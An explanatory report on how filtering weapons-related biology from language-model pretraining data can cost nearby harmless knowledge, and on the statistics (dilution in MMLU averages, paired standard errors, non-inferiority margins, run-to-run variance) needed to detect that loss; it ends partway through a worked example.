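# Why general benchmarks miss the capabilities lost to training-data filtering, and how to measure them

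## Data filtering and how its cost is usually measured

Data filtering means removing text on a chosen subject from the training data of a language model, the kind of text-predicting program that chatbots run on, so that the model does not learn that subject. Developers routinely filter out duplicates and abusive material. Some also filter for safety, to try to keep a model from learning things that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reported that OpenAI described such a filter, aimed especially at hazardous biosecurity knowledge, in the documentation of an open-weights model.

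Dangerous knowledge usually overlaps with useful knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of virology papers, which can make a model better at assisting with harmful biology. A model also needs those papers, or text much like them, to explain how a vaccine works. A filter's *collateral loss* is any harmless or protective ability that a model loses through filtering.

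The *filtered topic* is the subject that developers want to remove from the training data. The *near domain* is harmless subject matter that shares vocabulary, facts or methods with the filtered topic, and the *far domain* is subject matter that has little in common with it. If the filtered topic is medicine, for example, general biology is in the near domain, and law and history are in the far domain.

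### What a model does in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Developers train the model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

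This procedure reduces the *loss*, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one quarter gives 1.39, and certainty gives zero, so lower is better. The model learns facts because they help it predict the next token. For example, it cannot reliably complete a sentence about which organ makes insulin without having learned something about the pancreas.

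Later stages turn the resulting base model into an assistant and teach it which requests to refuse. But the core knowledge forms in pretraining, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out. This is the main argument for filtering at that stage. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, adds that knowledge is hard to remove completely from a finished model without damaging other abilities.

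### How a filter decides what to remove

Most filters work on whole documents. A classifier, usually a much smaller model, reads each document and scores how strongly it resembles the filtered topic. Developers choose a threshold and drop every document that scores above it. They can also decide in advance how much data to remove. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones until it had cut 20% of all tokens.

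The classifier threshold considerably affects how much data a filter removes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that could bear on weapons, using a list of suspect terms followed by a classifier. The filter removed about 2% of the documents meant for the last phase of training with the classifier's threshold at 0.5, and about 5% with it at 0.0105.

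A document filter must keep or drop a whole text, even when only one sentence is sensitive. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give an example from their own data, an article on water-saving hydroponic farming that mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. They instead score every token in context, since "virus" may be a term from medicine or computer security, and act only on the tokens above a threshold, using either loss masking or removal. Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens in the model's input, but training ignores how well the model predicts them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, which keeps them out of the input but leaves gaps in sentences. The experiments on text at increasing distance from the filtered topic test whether either method reduces collateral loss.

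### Precision, recall and the harmless neighbours

*Precision* and *recall* measure how well a filter sorts documents. Precision is the share of removed documents that were on the filtered topic, and recall is the share of on-topic documents that the filter removed. Moving the filter's threshold usually raises one and lowers the other.

A corpus of 10,000 documents might contain 100 on the filtered topic, 500 on ordinary biology, and 9,400 on other things. The classifier scores each document from 0 to 1, and the developer compares a lenient threshold with a strict one, which is lower and so removes more documents.

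| | Lenient: remove above 0.8 | Strict: remove above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| On-topic documents removed (of 100) | 70 | 98 |
| Ordinary biology removed (of 500) | 10 | 145 |
| Other documents removed (of 9,400) | 0 | 2 |
| Precision | 70 / 80 = 88% | 98 / 245 = 40% |
| Recall | 70% | 98% |

The strict filter catches 28 additional dangerous documents but also removes 137 additional harmless ones. It removes only 1.5% of the harmless corpus, but nearly all of that text is biology, so the model loses 29% of its training text in that subject.

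The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from how classifiers score text. A classifier responds to vocabulary and content, so it scores a textbook chapter on viral replication closer to a paper on making a virus more transmissible than to a page of contract law. Harmless biology therefore ranks just below the dangerous material, and lowering the threshold removes it before other harmless text.

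O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract 6,178 terms from papers on sensitive biology, and their filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. The terms include "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells". On labelled test documents, the term list had a recall of about 98% and a precision of between 44% and 58%, depending on the test set. Together with the reported accuracy, these figures imply that the list flagged more than half of the harmless test documents, many of which were general biology papers. In the web text for pretraining, it flagged only 8.4% of all documents. The precision figure does not carry over to web text, where the mix of documents is quite different, but one would expect this gap between the two rates if the filter's mistakes cluster in the near domain.

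Developers have reason to accept such mistakes, because a dangerous document left in the data can teach the model material the filter was meant to exclude. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers may discover such a failure only at the end of a long training run. O'Brien and colleagues say they preferred to filter too much.

### The matched pair

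To estimate a filter's effect, researchers train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The two models, called a *matched pair*, have the same architecture and are trained on the same number of tokens. The difference between them is the estimated effect of the filter.

Filtering shortens the corpus, so researchers have to make up the difference to train the filtered and unfiltered models on the same amount of data. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, repeating part of the data for the filtered models. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool, so that the filtered set had as many examples as the unfiltered one. Both methods give the filtered model more training on the subjects that the filter leaves in. If a filter removes a tenth of the tokens and other text replaces them in proportion, the amount of text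 on each untouched subject grows by about 11%. Comparing the two models therefore measures the combined effect of removing some text and adding more of the rest, and the filtered model may gain a little in the far domain while it loses in the near domain.

Matched pairs are expensive because each comparison requires pretraining from scratch. The compute contract for the models in *Deep Ignorance* was $476,000, and O'Brien and colleagues did not intend those models to compete with the best of their size. In its account of *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI observed that companies that reported filtering for safety had not published a precise measure of its effect on their models' capabilities.

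### Benchmark accuracy and loss

Researchers most often test the pair on MMLU, a set of exam questions that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled from practice tests and other free online material for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. One professional medicine question describes a patient with low blood calcium after a thyroid operation and asks which vessel the surgeon must have damaged. In the original procedure, researchers give the model the question and the options, and count the letter to which it assigns the highest probability as its answer.

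MMLU is an *aggregate benchmark*, a test that reports one average over many subjects, although anyone with the answers can also score each subject separately. Hendrycks and colleagues computed accuracy over all the questions together, so each subject's weight is proportional to its number of questions. The *MMLU* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a testing tool, lists 14,042 test questions in the released version, including 1,534 on professional law, 310 on high-school biology and 144 on college biology. The two biology subjects together make up 3.2% of the test, less than a third of law's share.

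Researchers can also measure loss on text that the model did not see in training. This needs no exam questions, so it works for any subject with enough written material. Rathi and Radford, who filtered out medical text, measured loss on medical articles, on biology articles as the near domain, and on philosophy papers and papers from arXiv (a repository mostly for physics, mathematics and computer science) as the far domain. A rise of 0.1 in loss means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 10% less probability. Loss can reveal small changes in models too weak to do better than guessing on an exam, which is why Glarou and Jaggi use loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy. However, a model's loss on biology articles depends on how well it has learned the style of scientific prose as well as on its knowledge of biology, and a single figure does not separate the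 two.

### What an unchanged benchmark leaves open

Reports on filtering tend to summarise its effect on other capabilities in a phrase. O'Brien and colleagues report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities" in their abstract, and Chen and colleagues say in their summary that standard benchmarks "showed no significant drop". Both teams also tested biology, or biology and chemistry, separately, and those results are discussed with the other comparisons on exam questions. But most readers will remember the short versions, so it matters exactly what they would establish if they were entirely correct.

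An unchanged average benchmark score would rule out large, general damage. Filtering could make the whole corpus worse by removing well-written scientific text or leaving broken passages behind, and a model trained on it might then read and reason less well about everything. A large enough decline of this kind would lower scores in law, history and mathematics alike, and therefore the average. An unchanged average also makes a big loss in any heavily represented subject unlikely, unless a gain elsewhere cancelled it.

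Unchanged scores on "unrelated" tasks or "standard benchmarks" would not settle what happened close to the filtered topic. Unrelated tasks exclude the near domain by definition, and standard benchmarks give it little or no weight. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways "beyond the scope of standard benchmarks". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as unresolved whether filtering one domain can have substantial unintended effects on capabilities in another. Interpreting an unchanged average therefore requires knowing how far a model's abilities near the filtered topic could have fallen without changing it.

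Three abilities are at stake, and a filter could affect each of them differently. Take a filter against biological and chemical weapons:

- **Near-domain knowledge** is what a student needs from the model when asking why antibiotics do nothing against a cold.
- **Harm recognition** is the ability to tell harmful from harmless material. A model uses it to distinguish a parent who asks which cleaning products must never be mixed from someone who wants to produce a toxic gas. Rathi and Radford set out the worry that a model may have to know something about dangerous material in order to respond to it properly, for example by refusing. MMLU does not test this directly.
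- **Far-domain skills** cover the rest, such as explaining a clause in a rental contract. Most of MMLU's questions fall here.

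## How an average score hides a loss in a few subjects

The score on an aggregate benchmark is a weighted average of the scores in its subjects. If w is the near domain's share of the questions, a filter changes the total score by

change in total = w × (change in near domain) + (1 − w) × (change in all other subjects)

If the other subjects stay the same, the second term is zero and the total falls by only w times the near-domain loss.

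High-school and college biology make up 454 of the 14,042 questions in EvalScope's listing of MMLU, or 3.2%. (The original paper by Hendrycks and colleagues gives 14,079 test questions, slightly more than the released version.) If accuracy in biology falls by 10 points, the model gets about 45 more questions wrong, and its total score falls by 0.32 points. Giving all 57 subjects equal weight would barely help, since the two biology subjects would then make up 3.5% of the average.

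Even a complete loss of biology knowledge would be hard to see in the overall score. If a model's biology score fell from 50% to the 25% expected from guessing, its overall score would fall by 0.8 points. A fall from 100% to 25% in biology would lower the overall score by 2.4 points.

The share depends on which subjects count as part of the near domain. Adding virology and medical genetics brings the near domain to 720 questions, or 5.1%. Adding anatomy, clinical knowledge and the two medicine subjects brings it to 1,565, or 11%. A 10-point fall across all of these would lower the average score by 1.1 points. A narrow loss is therefore much harder to see in the average than a broad one. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this dilution by scoring high-school and college biology separately from a general score that covers 53 of the 57 subjects.

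### The standard error of a difference

A fall of 0.3 points would still be informative if researchers could measure the total score precisely enough. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set that its makers could have asked. A model's score on the sample differs by chance from its score on the larger set, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference.

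People use MMLU to judge what a model knows about biology or law in general, so the choice of questions is a source of error. The change on the 14,042 actual questions is known exactly, and in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) accepts that this is enough when only those questions matter, as in a driving test with published questions.

For two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n questions, the simplest formula treats the two scores as independent:

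unpaired standard error = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

If both models score 50%, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.60 points on all of MMLU and 3.3 points on the 454 biology questions. The 0.32-point fall in the overall score is therefore about half its standard error.

The two models answer the same questions, however, and tend to find the same ones hard. Miller recommends taking the difference on each question first. A question counts as 1 if only the unfiltered model gets it right, −1 if only the filtered model does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. If d is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, and δ is the difference in accuracy, then

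paired standard error = √[(d − δ²) / n], or roughly √(d / n)

At a disagreement rate of 20%, this gives 0.38 points on the whole test and 2.1 points on biology.

Before training, it is uncertain how often the filtered and unfiltered models will disagree. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate at around 10% for a model and a compressed copy of itself. Wang compared many pairs of different models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is accuracy, which implies a disagreement rate of about 25% at 50% accuracy. The filtered and unfiltered models come from separate training runs on mostly the same text, so a rate between these two figures, such as 20%, seems a reasonable assumption.

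Both formulas assume that questions are independent. Several questions about one passage carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. It would also increase the standard error on a biology test with ten questions from each of a few articles.

### The minimum detectable loss

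The *minimum detectable loss* is the smallest drop in score that a test of a given size can reliably detect. "Reliably" usually means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the loss is real, and a 5% chance of one if there is no true difference.

Under that convention, researchers call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Chance pushes the measured fall above or below the true one, so a true fall of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass the threshold only half of the time. To pass it 80% of the time, the true fall must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

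minimum detectable loss = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

| | All of MMLU (14,042 questions) | Biology only (454 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when biology accuracy drops 10 points | 0.32 points | 10 points |
| Standard error, unpaired | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| Standard error, paired, 20% disagreement | 0.38 | 2.1 |
| Minimum detectable loss, unpaired | 1.7 | 9.3 |
| Minimum detectable loss, paired | 1.1 | 5.9 |

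With the paired method, the biology questions would reveal a 10-point loss more than 99% of the time, but the total score would show a significant change only about one time in seven. Accuracy in biology would have to fall by 33 points to lower the total by the required 1.1 points, but a model at 50% can lose only 25 points before it reaches chance.

The larger test does worse because its additional questions dilute the biology loss more than they reduce the standard error. With 31 times as many questions, the loss shrinks by a factor of 31, but the standard error shrinks only by a factor of 5.6, the square root of 31. The ratio of the loss to its standard error therefore falls by a factor of 5.6. Adding far-domain questions to a benchmark makes a near-domain loss harder to find, even though it makes the total more precise.

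Turning the formula around gives the number of questions needed to detect a fall of δ:

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / δ² for the unpaired comparison

n = 7.85 × d / δ² for the paired comparison

Detecting a 3-point fall from about 50% takes about 4,400 questions in an unpaired comparison, or 1,700 in a paired comparison with 20% disagreement. At Wang's disagreement rate of 25%, the paired comparison would take 2,200. MMLU's two biology subjects have far fewer questions than any of these figures. Miller's example requires only 969 questions for the same 3-point difference because he assumes that the test scores each answer by its probability rather than just as right or wrong, which reduces the variance. Detecting the 0.32-point fall in the total would take about 150,000 questions.

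Kübler and colleagues showed that falls of 0.3 points can be statistically significant. They pooled several benchmarks and compared models with their optimised versions. A model and its optimised version disagree less often than two separately trained models. Their test uses only the questions on which the two models disagree. If the optimisation did no harm, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either model, so the number of questions lost should behave like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

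Scoring every subject separately can produce false positives. With 57 comparisons at the 5% level, about three significant changes are expected even if the filter did nothing. A researcher who picks the worst subject afterwards will nearly always find an apparent loss. *evalci* (2026), which presents software built on Miller's methods, re-analysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by deciding before the test which subjects form the near domain.

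### "No significant drop" and non-inferiority

Suppose that exactly one model in a matched pair is right on 91 of the 454 biology questions, the unfiltered model on 52 and the filtered model on 39. The filtered model then gets 13 fewer questions right, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. If the filter had no effect, a split at least this unfavourable to the filtered model would occur about one time in ten, so the drop is not statistically significant by the usual test.

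The standard error here is 2.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 7.0. The test did not detect a drop, but it does not rule one out, since a loss of 6 points fits the data about as well as no loss does.

A small benchmark is more likely to miss a real loss. With 100 questions, and two models that disagree on 20% of them, four out of five comparisons would miss a true 5-point fall. The usual significance test therefore gives a developer who wants to report no significant drop a reason to use fewer questions.

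A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing any results, the developer sets a margin m, the largest loss that would be acceptable. The starting assumption is that the filtered model is worse by at least m, and the data have to rule this out. In practice, the developer calculates

upper bound on the loss = measured loss + 1.645 × standard error

and claims non-inferiority only if this bound is below m. In the example it is 6.3 points, so the filtered model would fail at a margin of 3 points or even 5. A small test gives a large standard error and a high bound, so it now counts against the developer. The margin has to come first because anyone who has seen the result can pick one that the model passes.

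An equivalence test applies the same procedure in both directions to show that two models differ by less than m. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) used this test as the standard for auditing published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None of the 16 eligible claims stated a numerical margin in advance, and none came with the answers to individual questions that a reader would need to check the claim.

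Singh also calculated how many questions such claims require. On MMLU, compressed and original models typically disagree on 14% of questions. At that rate, a 1-point margin requires 8,656 questions, a 2-point margin 2,164, and a 3-point margin 962. These counts give a non-inferiority test 80% power. Singh presents them as requirements for equivalence, but an equivalence test can fail by chance on either side, and the formula accounts for only one. An equivalence test with 80% power would need about 3,000 questions at the 2-point margin. All of these counts assume that the true difference is zero. If the filtered model is slightly worse, more questions are needed to show that the loss stays within the margin.

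Developers who have not set a margin can report the upper bound on the loss and let readers decide whether a loss of that size would matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, did this, reporting the smallest margin that its data supported.

A very large test can lead to the opposite mistake, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, is a milder example. Four models' scores differed statistically significantly between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well within a 10-point margin.

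Chen and colleagues report "no significant drop" on standard benchmarks in their post's summary, but the post sets no margin. A margin on the total score would not have ruled out a large loss in biology. A filtered model shown to be within 1 point on all of MMLU may still have lost up to 31 points on the two biology subjects, if the rest of its score held steady. The margin has to apply to the near domain itself.

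### Variation between training runs

Two models trained on the same data in the same way can still differ in what they get right, because training starts from random weights and usually takes the text in a random order. Comparing one filtered model with one matched unfiltered model cannot separate this variation from the effect of the filter.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. On MMLU, the standard deviation between runs, averaged over training, was 0.57 points in the usual format and 0.22 points in a version that was easier for the models. On COPA, a reasoning test with only 100 questions, it was 2.15 points. For most benchmarks, the spread between runs was well below the margin of error from the choice of questions.

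Other studies give different impressions of how much scores vary between training runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a standard deviation across three runs of 0.1 points on MMLU and up to 0.9 on other tests. But those runs shared the first 90% of their training, so fully separate runs would probably vary more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight different random seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the error from sampling 1,000 questions.

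Error bars based on questions do capture some of this. If a new run gains a few questions here and loses a few there, the disagreement rate rises and so does the paired standard error. What they omit is any shift that affects many questions together, for example if one run happens to learn biology slightly better throughout. If such shifts have a standard deviation of τ, and there are k runs on each side, then

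total standard error = √[(standard error from questions)² + 2τ² / k]

Adding questions to the test reduces only the first term. If τ were 1 point for biology, comparing a single matched pair could not reliably detect a loss smaller than 4 points, however long the test was. It is unclear how large τ is for subjects closely related to a filtered topic, because these studies measured whole benchmarks.

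Repeating the training runs would settle the matter, but few researchers can afford it. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that independent repetitions are uncommon in pretraining comparisons even for models of a few billion parameters. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) suggest a cheaper substitute, which is to measure how much the score fluctuates over the last saved versions of a single run. They trained 20 models with a billion parameters, half with different initial weights and half with different data orders, and compared this fluctuation with the spread between runs. Across benchmarks, the two were closely related, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. A developer with only one pair of models can use the fluctuation as a rough guide to τ.

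### Scores near the floor and the ceiling

A model that scores 25% on four-option questions does no better than guessing, so filtering cannot lower its score much further. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU in 2020, versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters scored about 25%, and only the largest, with 175 billion, did clearly better, at 43.9%.

A low score can also reflect difficulty with the format. Madaan and colleagues' ten models averaged 25.9% on standard MMLU after training on 210 billion tokens. The same models scored 37.5% in the *cloze format*, which omits the list of choices and scores each answer by the probability that the model gives its text. The models evidently knew something about the subjects but could not yet match an answer to its letter. A 13-billion-parameter model that the team trained for longer suddenly improved on the standard format around 800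 billion tokens. Both models in a matched pair would score near 25% if tested before such a jump, whatever the filter had removed.

Guessing also hides part of the loss when a model scores above the floor. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. When k falls by 10 percentage points, accuracy falls by only 7.5. Chen and colleagues report their exam results as a chance-corrected score, which subtracts the accuracy of random guessing from both models' scores and gives the filtered model's remainder as a share of the unfiltered model's. This makes the scale fairer but adds no information, and for a model near the floor it enlarges the error bars along with the loss.

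MMLU has become too easy for leading models. By June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed an open-weights model in fifth place at 90.6% and OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B at 90.0%, both above the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for experts. Leading models also score above 87% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, according to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*. Stanford HAI observes in its *AI Index Report 2026* that models now take only months to saturate tests meant to stay challenging for years.

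A strong model knows the answers to most of these questions better than it needs to. It may have read the same fact in a thousand documents, and still answer correctly after a filter removes half of them. Test theory usually describes the chance of a correct answer as an S-shaped curve that rises with ability and flattens at the top. On the standard logistic curve, the slope at accuracy p is proportional to p(1 − p), so a small decline in ability lowers a score of 90% only about a third as much as a score of 50%. The standard error also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly, so the loss is harder to detect. The filter may have damaged specialised knowledge that an exam for students doesn't cover.

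### Gains in other subjects

So far, scores in the other subjects have stayed the same. But on MMLU, a gain of 0.33 points on the other 13,588 questions would offset a 10-point loss in biology, leaving the average unchanged.

Such a gain is plausible because, in a matched pair, other text replaces what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed 8.4% of pretraining documents, so replacing them would give each untouched subject about 9% more text. If accuracy on the other questions rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in text, the additional 9% would add almost 0.4 points, enough to hide the loss. The true gain may be smaller, since the extra text was repeated, and a model learns less from a repeated document than from a new one.

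Replacement text can also offset a loss inside the near domain. When O'Brien and colleagues applied their milder filter in the last phase of training, they replaced the removed documents with others that contained suspect terms but that the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of scientific text similar. This is a sensible way to limit collateral loss, but the result reflects both the filter and the added science. A developer who removes the same documents and fills the gap with ordinary web text could see a larger fall in biology.

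Gains and losses on individual questions routinely cancel out in an average score. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, and the two models had the same accuracy in 145 of them. In 128 of those, the models still got different questions right. Compression is a different change from filtering, and many of these differences may be due to chance, but an identical score is still weak evidence that two models answer the same questions correctly.

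### The general factor in benchmark scores

An unchanged score in one area does not show that a model's other abilities are unchanged, even though models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared 77 base models from 21 families on MMLU and on tests of common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. They used principal component analysis to find the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. Within a family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Ruan and colleagues also cite a study by Ilić in which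 a single factor accounted for 85% of performance on two public leaderboards.

Ruan and colleagues used these components to forecast GPT-4's performance as an agent (a program that carries out tasks over many steps) from the results of weaker models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes such forecasts as more accurate than ones based on compute and parameter counts.

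Scores on different subjects correlate strongly across models because the models compared differ greatly in size and amount of training, and more training tends to improve biology, law and mathematics together. In a matched pair, the two models have the same size and amount of training, and only the data on one subject differs. Height and weight are similarly correlated across children because both increase with age, yet a child who loses weight through illness does not become shorter. This correlation therefore cannot establish that law scores will fall along with biology scores when a filter removes biology text.

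Ruan and colleagues entered MMLU as a single score, so their analysis also could not show differences in performance between its biology and law questions. The 3% of variation that the first three components leave unexplained therefore does not measure how much performance in one subject can deviate from the others.

This limits the value of testing a filtered model on more general benchmarks. Ten tests that all follow the same general factor will confirm more precisely that general ability is intact, but they may contain hardly any questions about the near domain. Shortening a benchmark by keeping only the questions that best predict the total score could also discard the specialised questions on which a filtered model does worse.

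### When a broad average is the right measure

A developer could reasonably judge a filter by its effect on the average score, because most people use a general assistant for many things. If 3% of their questions concern biology and the model gets an additional 10% of those wrong, only 3 in every 1,000 answers get worse. The developer may well consider this loss small compared with the reduced risk of helping someone build a weapon, and giving biology special attention would exaggerate the loss. The results on the general factor partly support this view, since a broad score predicts performance on other complex tasks.

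The argument holds if the benchmark's subjects have about the same weight as in actual use, errors do about the same harm in every subject, and gains in one subject make up for losses in another.

MMLU was not designed to meet the first condition. The number of questions per subject depends on how many Hendrycks and colleagues could find online. Professional law has more than three times as many questions as the two biology subjects combined, and moral scenarios has about twice as many, but there is no reason to think users' questions follow the same proportions. A developer with records of real use could reweight the subjects to match it and calculate a more meaningful average.

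The other two conditions depend on who uses the model and what for. A wrong answer about which medicines are dangerous together can do more harm than a wrong date in a history essay. A small improvement in law does not compensate a biology student, who experiences nearly the full 10-point loss because almost all of their questions fall in the near domain.

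## Why knowledge near the filtered topic is lost first

A filter meant to remove weapons-related biology can also weaken a model's knowledge of harmless biology. The filter misclassifies some harmless documents as dangerous, mostly in subjects close to the filtered topic. Some harmless facts appear mainly in the documents the filter removes, so they may then appear too rarely in the training data for the model to learn them.

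### Why a filter's mistakes fall close to its boundary

A classifier's score for a document is roughly the document's true closeness to the topic plus some error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a harmless document whose true closeness is one standard deviation below the threshold has a 16% chance of removal. The chance is 2.3% at two standard deviations and about 3 in 100,000 at four. If the developer lowers the threshold by one standard deviation, the first document's risk rises to 50% and the second's to 16%, but the third's rises only to about 1 in 740. Nearly all the additional mistakes therefore fall in the near domain.

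The boundary depends partly on how the filtered topic is defined. Rathi and Radford counted virology, immunology, human physiology and medical genetics as medicine, but not epidemiology, psychology, childcare or non-medical genetics. Many texts include material from both sides of that line. A report on an outbreak, for instance, usually covers both how the disease spreads and what it does to the body.

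A document filter removes whole documents, so even a correct removal can discard harmless knowledge. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but by their token labels only about half of the text in those documents was medical. A perfectly accurate document filter would still have removed the non-medical text.

### How often a model must come across a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) provided the early evidence on rare facts in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each of many trivia questions, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. On a second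 set of questions, people did best on the rarest ones, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the documents caused the difference. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained it again. Accuracy fell a lot on questions with many relevant documents in the original corpus, but only a little on questions with few, because the original model had hardly known those facts. Common knowledge would therefore suffer most from a filter that removed every mention of each fact, but a topic filter rarely does this to common harmless facts, because most of their mentions are in other kinds of text.

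Counting documents overstates how often a fact appears in the training data. When Kandpal and colleagues checked documents for 300 questions by hand, only a third contained enough to answer the question. Later experiments avoid this problem by inserting invented facts a known number of times. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) added biographies of 20,000 fictitious people to web text, each between 1 and 256 times, and trained a model with about 40 million parameters on the mixture. The model rarely learned facts seen eight times or fewer. The share of facts it could recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tested models with 360 million parameters on multiple-choice questions. Their accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

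The two experiments differ about tenfold in the number of exposures needed, so no single number will hold for every model and test. Other results show that frequency isn't the only factor. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a one-billion-parameter model through training and found that it learned some facts with only 1 to 10 mentions and forgot some with more than 1,000. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), models needed fewer presentations to memorise rarer sequences. In its 12-layer models, a sequence ten times further down the frequency ranking needed about a fifth as many presentations. If that sequence also appeared a tenth as often, the model would still take twice as long to memorise it, so rare material remains at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than a fixed threshold would imply.

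### Thresholds in a topic's share of the data

A filter also reduces a subject's share of the training data, which can affect what a model learns separately from the number of exposures. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text in different proportions. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of the data, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, given four times as many biographies, had near-zero accuracy at shares up to 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

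Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the smaller model went through each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold for a simple skill, calculating the slope of the line between two points, so the effect extends beyond facts about people.

They explain it by limited capacity. Suppose a model can store only a certain number of bits, and training fills that space with whatever reduces the loss most. A fact that contains H bits of information and appears with frequency f costs the model f × H in average loss while it remains unlearned. Each bit spent on storing it therefore saves f. The same bit could instead improve prediction of all the other text. If the loss on that text falls with model size M as A/M^α, the saving there is αA/M^(α+1). The model stores the fact only if f is larger,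 which gives

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.28. They measured an exponent of 1.15 on biographies. At these values, a model ten times larger can learn facts 14 to 19 times rarer. They found a similar relation in three families of open models, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears.

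The theory implies that filtering out a modest share of a fact's mentions can stop the model from learning it if the fact was only just above the threshold. A filter that removes half the mentions of every fact may therefore push them all below the threshold, while one that removes every mention of half the facts leaves the other half unaffected. In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments with real Wikipedia biographies, discarding half of the biographies and repeating the rest more often made the model learn four times as many facts.

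These thresholds are not estimates of how much of a real corpus must be biology for a model to learn it. The models were small, and the invented facts were unrelated, so learning one did not help with the next. Gu and colleagues also point out that real subjects mix facts of different difficulty, each with its own threshold. Accuracy on biology as a whole could therefore decline smoothly while individual facts disappear abruptly.

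### A common and a rare fact under the same filter

Suppose a filter against dangerous virology removes 80% of specialist microbiology, 30% of school and college biology and 1% of everything else. Suppose also that the chance of recalling a fact follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of the number of documents that contain it, rising from 20% at 10 documents to 80% at 100. This is close to what Lu and Zhang measured. The document counts are invented.

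| Harmless fact | Specialist microbiology | School and college biology | Other text | All documents | Chance of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics do not work against viruses | 400 → 80 | 600 → 420 | 1,000 → 990 | 2,000 → 1,490 | 99% → 99% |
| Viruses that infect bacteria can ruin a batch of cheese | 50 → 10 | 10 → 7 | 5 → 5 | 65 → 22 | 70% → 39% |
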